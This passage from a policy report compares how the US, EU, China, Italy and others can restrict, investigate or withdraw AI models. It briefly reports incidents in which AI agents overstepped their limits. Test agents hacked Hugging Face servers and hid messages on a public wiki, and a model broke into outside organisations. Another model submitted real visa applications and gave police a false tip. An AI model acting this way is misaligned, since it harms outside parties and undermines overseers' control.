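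The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The designation shuts a company out of defence work and can keep other contractors from using its products in their own defence work.

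Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had based its two designations on different statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March, but an appeals panel in Washington left the other in place. Procurement pressure can hurt a developer, but here the government used it against a company that wanted stricter limits on its technology than the Pentagon did.

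### Federal policy in 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June dealt with AI models that are very good at finding software flaws. He had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, his adviser David Sacks helped make the process voluntary and shorten the government's testing period to 30 days.

The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the developer may then give the government early access. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order sets no penalty for not taking part. A company that declines to take part may still find it harder to win government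 contracts or to be chosen as a "trusted partner" with early access to other models.

The order also disclaims any intention to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Yet the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. The two are formally compatible because the clause means only that the June order creates no licensing power, and it does not remove powers that the department has, or believes it has, under export law.

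In September, after the OpenAI hack and further incidents at other companies, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of leading AI companies. Six frontier developers are involved, and the plan may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

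The tone hardened in October, after Anthropic reported several incidents of its own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. An Anthropic model also gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

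On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up to carry out the accord, announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional," but, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out, they did not explain what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident. The statement also did not define "incidents". It therefore lacks a clear trigger and a consequence, two of the four things that Schwab and colleagues look for in an enforceable reporting duty.

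The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

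Trump argues that new laws are unnecessary because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because a developer that sells to federal agencies and remembers the June export order has good reason to cooperate with the White House. But this pressure depends on what the administration in office wants, and a company cannot tell in advance which conduct will be sanctioned.

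### Bills that would let the government stop a model

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an emergency order would work as follows:

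1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage.
2. The Secretary orders a proportionate response, which can range from suspending certain accounts to shutting the system down.
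3. The company preserves the model's weights, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied. The department then verifies this through an audit, an inspection or technical data.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

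Under the bill, a company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. At that threshold, a company earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. But a company whose system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day from it, and could in principle pay the penalty and carry on. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which would be the more serious threat to the largest companies because defying it could put them in contempt of court.

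Supporters of the bill argue that no existing law guarantees that a developer can switch off a system that is out of control. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, calls this a gap in the law. Compared with the order against Anthropic, the bill would add a stated trigger, a report to Congress and a route to court.

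TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that build on these models would lose them overnight in a shutdown. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider smaller steps, such as slowing a system or moving users to an earlier version.

A more basic problem is that the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means simulating attacks to find weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face hack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into someone else's servers, but the bill's text leaves this unclear. The bill also would not have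 supported the June order against Anthropic, because finding a way around a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident. Unless the department changes the definition by rule, newly launched models may also fall outside the bill because they earned nothing the year before.

Lieu wanted the bill passed before the end of the year, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, when his party takes control of the chamber, so the proposal is likely to come up again.

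According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have considered intervening before a model's release. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

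Blocking a release makes sense if the worst harm could come soon after launch, or if a developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can take them back. But officials would have to predict danger, and if they wrongly judged a model dangerous, they would keep a useful product off the market. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Control over releases would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was still testing the model internally. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Thune was unsure whether the bill would make progress.

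The House plans from November focus on disclosure and testing. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks under the Commerce Department's oversight. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This provision put off some Democrats and safety advocates, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also leave room for stricter state rules. Developers understandably want one national standard, but if Congress sets a weak one and forbids states to go further, it could remove the few duties that now exist.

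The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw systems that are far more capable than people or that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its advantage is that it applies to development itself, so it could stop a dangerous system before anyone tests or releases it. According to Mission Local, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, so some people inside the industry share the worry behind the bill.

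Reason magazine argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the ban's precursor traits would cover systems already in use. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejects any moratorium because he thinks the United States would lose its lead over China, and says that companies can regulate themselves. Casar has since made a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and would presumably not affect most existing products.

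Any of these bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter regulation. Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, wrote that the only guardrail the technology needs is a strong and smart president.

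## What can the European Commission do to a model provider?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, test the model and tell the company to withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent many questions but had not announced any fine or withdrawal.

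### Who enforces the Act, and against whom

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Most providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but today's frontier models were released after that date.

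Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these duties and requires it to assign the work to its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so the EU's political executive makes the final decisions. This exclusive power covers only the Act's rules on models, so national regulators can still enforce other laws. Italy's data protection authority, for example, has restricted AI services under privacy law.

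Outsiders can prompt the AI Office to act. National regulators can ask it to use its powers, and under Article 89 a business that builds products on a model can complain about the provider. Under Article 90, a panel of 60 independent experts can send an alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees. According to the Future of Life Institute, the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

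### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and turns to its formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These dialogues resemble the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder, and the Act provides several of the middle rungs that the US export order lacked.

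The Commission can then formally request documents or other information under Article 91. It can fine a provider that refuses, or whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, even if its model breaks no other rule. In practice, a company that ignores the first request may get a second before it risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

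Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get the same access as the provider's own employees, including the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. Where necessary, the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking for business ties to the provider over at least the past year. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face hack did not have these rights.

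Article 93 then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the provider's duties under the Act;
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The text sets no separate condition for withdrawal. The Commission only has to consider it necessary and appropriate, but the company could argue in court that a milder step would have been enough. Although the measure is called a "request", a company that ignores it can be fined.

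Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case, which it can reopen if the provider breaks the commitment. Anthropic's undertakings to the US government in June had no comparable legal backing, at least in the published terms.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings. The implementing regulation requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears likely before a full investigation. These measures are the nearest European equivalent of the June order against Anthropic, but the Commerce Department did not have to allege any breach.

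A provider might challenge this emergency power because Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and the Act authorises the Commission to set only "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards for its proceedings. The courts would have to decide whether that authority covers a power to block a model.

### How large can the fine be?

Article 101 covers four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct: breaking the Act's rules for models, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum for each is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

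€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

Below that point the fixed sum is the maximum, and above it the percentage is. Three hypothetical providers show the effect:

| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75 per cent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 per cent |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 per cent |

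The maximum could ruin the smallest of these companies, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate. For the largest it comes to about eleven days of sales. That is far more than California's $1 million per violation, and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be above €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Even so, a large developer could find a breach profitable. If the €20 billion company sees a 50 per cent chance of the maximum fine, its expected penalty is €300 million, so a release that earns it an extra €400 million is still profitable on average. The limit also lags behind turnover when a company grows quickly. If turnover jumps from €10 billion to €30 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 1 per cent of current turnover.

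Withdrawal from the market hurts such a company more because it stops its European income. But if the company keeps selling the model, Article 101 provides only for another fine within the same limit, with no daily penalty like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The Commission could presumably bring a new case for continued disobedience, though, and many business customers would not want to depend on a model that the EU had banned.

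### The company's rights and the courts

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but it can act without hearing from the company if the matter is too urgent to wait.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask to see the evidence. To protect other firms' secrets, only outside lawyers and experts whom the company has named may read the unredacted file.

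In April, *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, called for stronger rights of defence and better security for models during evaluations. The security concern is reasonable, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves. The final regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and lets the Commission dismiss those who fail to protect confidential information.

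A provider can challenge any of the Commission's decisions under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose General Court hears such cases first. Under Article 101(5), the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul an unlawful withdrawal decision but cannot replace it with their own. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company that wants to keep selling its model during the case must persuade the court to grant interim relief. Without that relief, it could win years later, after customers have moved to a competitor.

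### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the Act could also cover a provider that sells its model only outside the EU if another firm builds the model into a product for the EU market, though it says this reading has yet to be confirmed in practice.

Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there, with an exception for some open-source models. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, but Article 101 allows fines on the provider, not the representative.

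Collecting a fine is harder if the provider has few assets in the EU. Article 299 of the EU treaty lets the Commission enforce a fine only against property inside the EU, such as bank accounts or money that local customers owe the company. The Commission would need help from foreign courts to collect elsewhere, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

The Commission's stronger lever is therefore access to customers. A developer that wants to keep selling in a market of some 450 million people has good reason to pay a fine. If it leaves, it loses those sales, and the Commission can still fine it for earlier breaches until the time limit in the implementing regulation runs out. But the Commission also loses most of its influence over a company that leaves. Market withdrawal covers only supply within the EU, so the company can keep training the model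 and selling it elsewhere. If the company has published the weights, people in Europe may already have their own copies.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

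Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview with Euractiv that week. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked them how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

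The Commission sharpened its language in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

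In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that had broken into three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

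In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

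Four months of questions is not an unusual pace for the Commission, though it may look timid after a summer of hacks. Christoph compares it with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. But a developer that expects a fine to take years has less reason to hurry than one that expects its model to be withdrawn.

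### Does the Act cover models inside a company?

Both incidents under investigation happened during testing, which could defeat the Commission's case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told Euronews in October that this exemption might put the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

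The Commission will probably answer that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Act partly supports this view. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen well before release. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so it is harder to invoke for a test of a model that Europeans can already use.

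The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never offers in Europe. A developer could use such a model for its own research for years, and a model can do damage outside the company before anyone can buy it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission would have no power over that model under these rules, however dangerous it was.

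### Staff, skill and pressure from Washington

The AI Office had more than 140 employees this spring, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office then added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 members. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

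The office can draw on outside help from its scientific panel, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and the EU's cybersecurity agency. By 10 September the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These experts can do little without access to the models, and the EU had asked Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Since August the Commission has been able to compel such access.

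The Commission still has not announced using this power against any provider, so it depends largely on what companies report about themselves. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, several advocacy groups and researchers asked for the means to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

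The Commission may also be reluctant to punish American companies. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under another digital law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Because the Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, it must weigh any fine for OpenAI against what Washington might do to European exporters. An independent agency would face that conflict less directly.

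The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes accept the risk. The Commission may also find it easier to act on the agent incidents than to enforce competition law, because the White House has itself told AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the harm. Trump could still object to a European fine, but he would find it harder to portray the underlying demand as an attack on American business.

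## How do China and other countries stop or restrict AI services?

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register AI services such as chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. Other countries have mostly used older laws on privacy and illegal content. Italy's data protection authority used such laws in 2023 to force ChatGPT offline for four weeks. South Korea and Japan have passed new AI laws but deliberately made them lenient.

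### Approval before release in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require an assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
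2. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with documents on its data and safeguards. The office can test the model itself.
3. The national CAC reviews the application and decides whether to register the service.
4. After the launch, the company must remove illegal output, retrain the model so that it does not recur, and report it. Inspectors can ask how the algorithm works and where the training data came from.

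A company cannot lawfully launch a service without this "filing", so it works as a licence requirement, although officially it is only a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

The tests mostly check a model's output for problems such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. They provide much less evidence about whether the model could break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without this review. The EU's exemption for research models may leave a similar gap.

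If a registered service breaks the rules, the CAC can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. It can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the fines. Authorities can fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if it fails to stop the spread of prohibited content and the consequences are especially grave, and they can fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each. They can also close the app or revoke the company's permits.

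The maximum fine is close to California's $1 million, and is just as small for a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. Losing a permit would hurt the company far more, and a personal fine may worry a manager who would not be concerned by a corporate one. Companies that breach China's personal data law can also be fined up to 5 per cent of their annual turnover.

### How China enforces its rules

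In one CAC campaign against AI misuse, authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The targets included false information, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. These totals are evidence of a very active regulator, but most of the cases concern people who use AI, not the companies that train the models.

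Some cases involve developers more directly. The CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, as Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Cases that the CAC published on 15 September also covered security assessments and firms that resell access to large models, according to HexCode (2026) in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*.

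Companies often act before any public order. In April 2026 the CAC issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality to build a lasting emotional connection with users. Tencent removed its custom agents in June, and users protested because they lost their chat histories. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen then told users they would switch off similar features by 15 July, the day the rules took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Doubao cited only product adjustments. The companies may have decided that compliance was too expensive, or officials may have made their expectations known privately.

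Chinese regulators often summon companies for private talks, called *yuetan*. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology firms to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, apparently without publishing an order. Such pressure can be very effective because the companies need the regulator's goodwill for their next product.

Outsiders cannot measure how effective China's system is. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the services it has registered, but not the applications it has rejected or the changes it demanded before approving others. It also chooses which penalties to publicise. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a Chinese developer has delayed or abandoned a model because an official objected, or whether the objection was about safety.

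### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. Companies could still export the restricted technologies with a licence.

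The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, says that this applies even to exports already under way, and that in most cases control does not mean a ban. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. That is a little hard to believe, since Washington and Beijing had just agreed to cut some tariffs and start talks on AI.

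EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft separates the transfer of a technology from access to a service. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website would generally not be receiving an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in June, when it required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's models. The Chinese approach is clearer in law and lets companies keep their foreign customers. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would do little about Chinese models that people abroad have already downloaded.

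### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to force a leading chatbot offline. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT could not serve Italian users without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

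On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to return. The company had to:

- explain to users and others how it processed their data;
- identify a valid legal basis for using personal data to train its models;
- let people object to that use, and ask for false information about them to be corrected or erased;
- ask for users' ages when they registered, and plan a stronger age check;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

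OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making most of the changes, and the Garante allowed it more time for the age checks. Anthropic had no such list of required changes when the US government cut off its models. But the Garante's conditions dealt with privacy and would not have made a model with dangerous abilities safer.

Much later, in December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month information campaign, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records the Garante's allegations that OpenAI failed to report the data breach, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, gave users too little information, had no age verification and did not run the campaign ordered in 2023. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times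 its Italian revenue in the relevant period.

The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach happened, but had set one up in Ireland before the Garante imposed the fine. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the judgment as proof of a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. The criticism seems fair, because a company that settles in another member state during an investigation can waste years of the first regulator's work.

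The four-week suspension changed OpenAI's conduct more than the fine did. It took effect immediately, and the company could end it by making specific changes.

The Garante tried the same approach on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. OpenAI, which had wanted to return to Italy, had negotiated instead. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could reportedly still use the website.

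### How regulators responded to Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. It also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Regulators in many countries faced the same conduct at the same time, which allows an unusually direct comparison of their powers.

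| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Gave X until 9 January to explain its safeguards |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to preserve documents about Grok |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's Attorney General | Opened an investigation |
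| 16 January | California's Attorney General | Sent xAI, Grok's developer, a cease-and-desist letter |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X |

X first limited image generation to paying users, which critics called "monetizing abuse". In mid-January it announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. X did this after the first blocks and the start of the British case, but before California's letter and the EU proceedings. It is unclear which pressure mattered most, but limiting the change to places where such images are illegal suggests that the law influenced X more than the public outrage, which was worldwide.

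Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because their governments could order internet providers to block Grok without first proving a breach in court. The Philippines also blocked it for several days. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised stronger safeguards. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the violations returned. Blocking a service this way is quick, but governments can easily abuse it to silence critics, so Britain's slower procedure has some merit.

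In its letter, California demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the illegal images, and gave it five days to show what steps it was taking. A cease-and-desist letter is a threat to sue and carries no penalty of its own, but officials can prepare one within days because no judge has to approve it.

Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before making a final decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had only just begun to decide whether X had broken the law. By then Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok, and X had fixed a flaw that let users see pornography without proving their age.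 But Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked, but only if the breach is continuing. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains that a site can therefore escape an order by shutting out British users, though it could easily let them back in. Even an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent action itself, with suitable limits.

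The EU case was also still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. If the Commission agrees, it could stop platforms from leaving awkward products out of their risk reports.

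An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the rules themselves have gaps. They searched 200 websites and found that about one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, but the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours. Vergnolle's argument is strong for X, which existing law clearly covers, but better enforcement against X would not reach the smaller sites.

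### Two deliberately light laws

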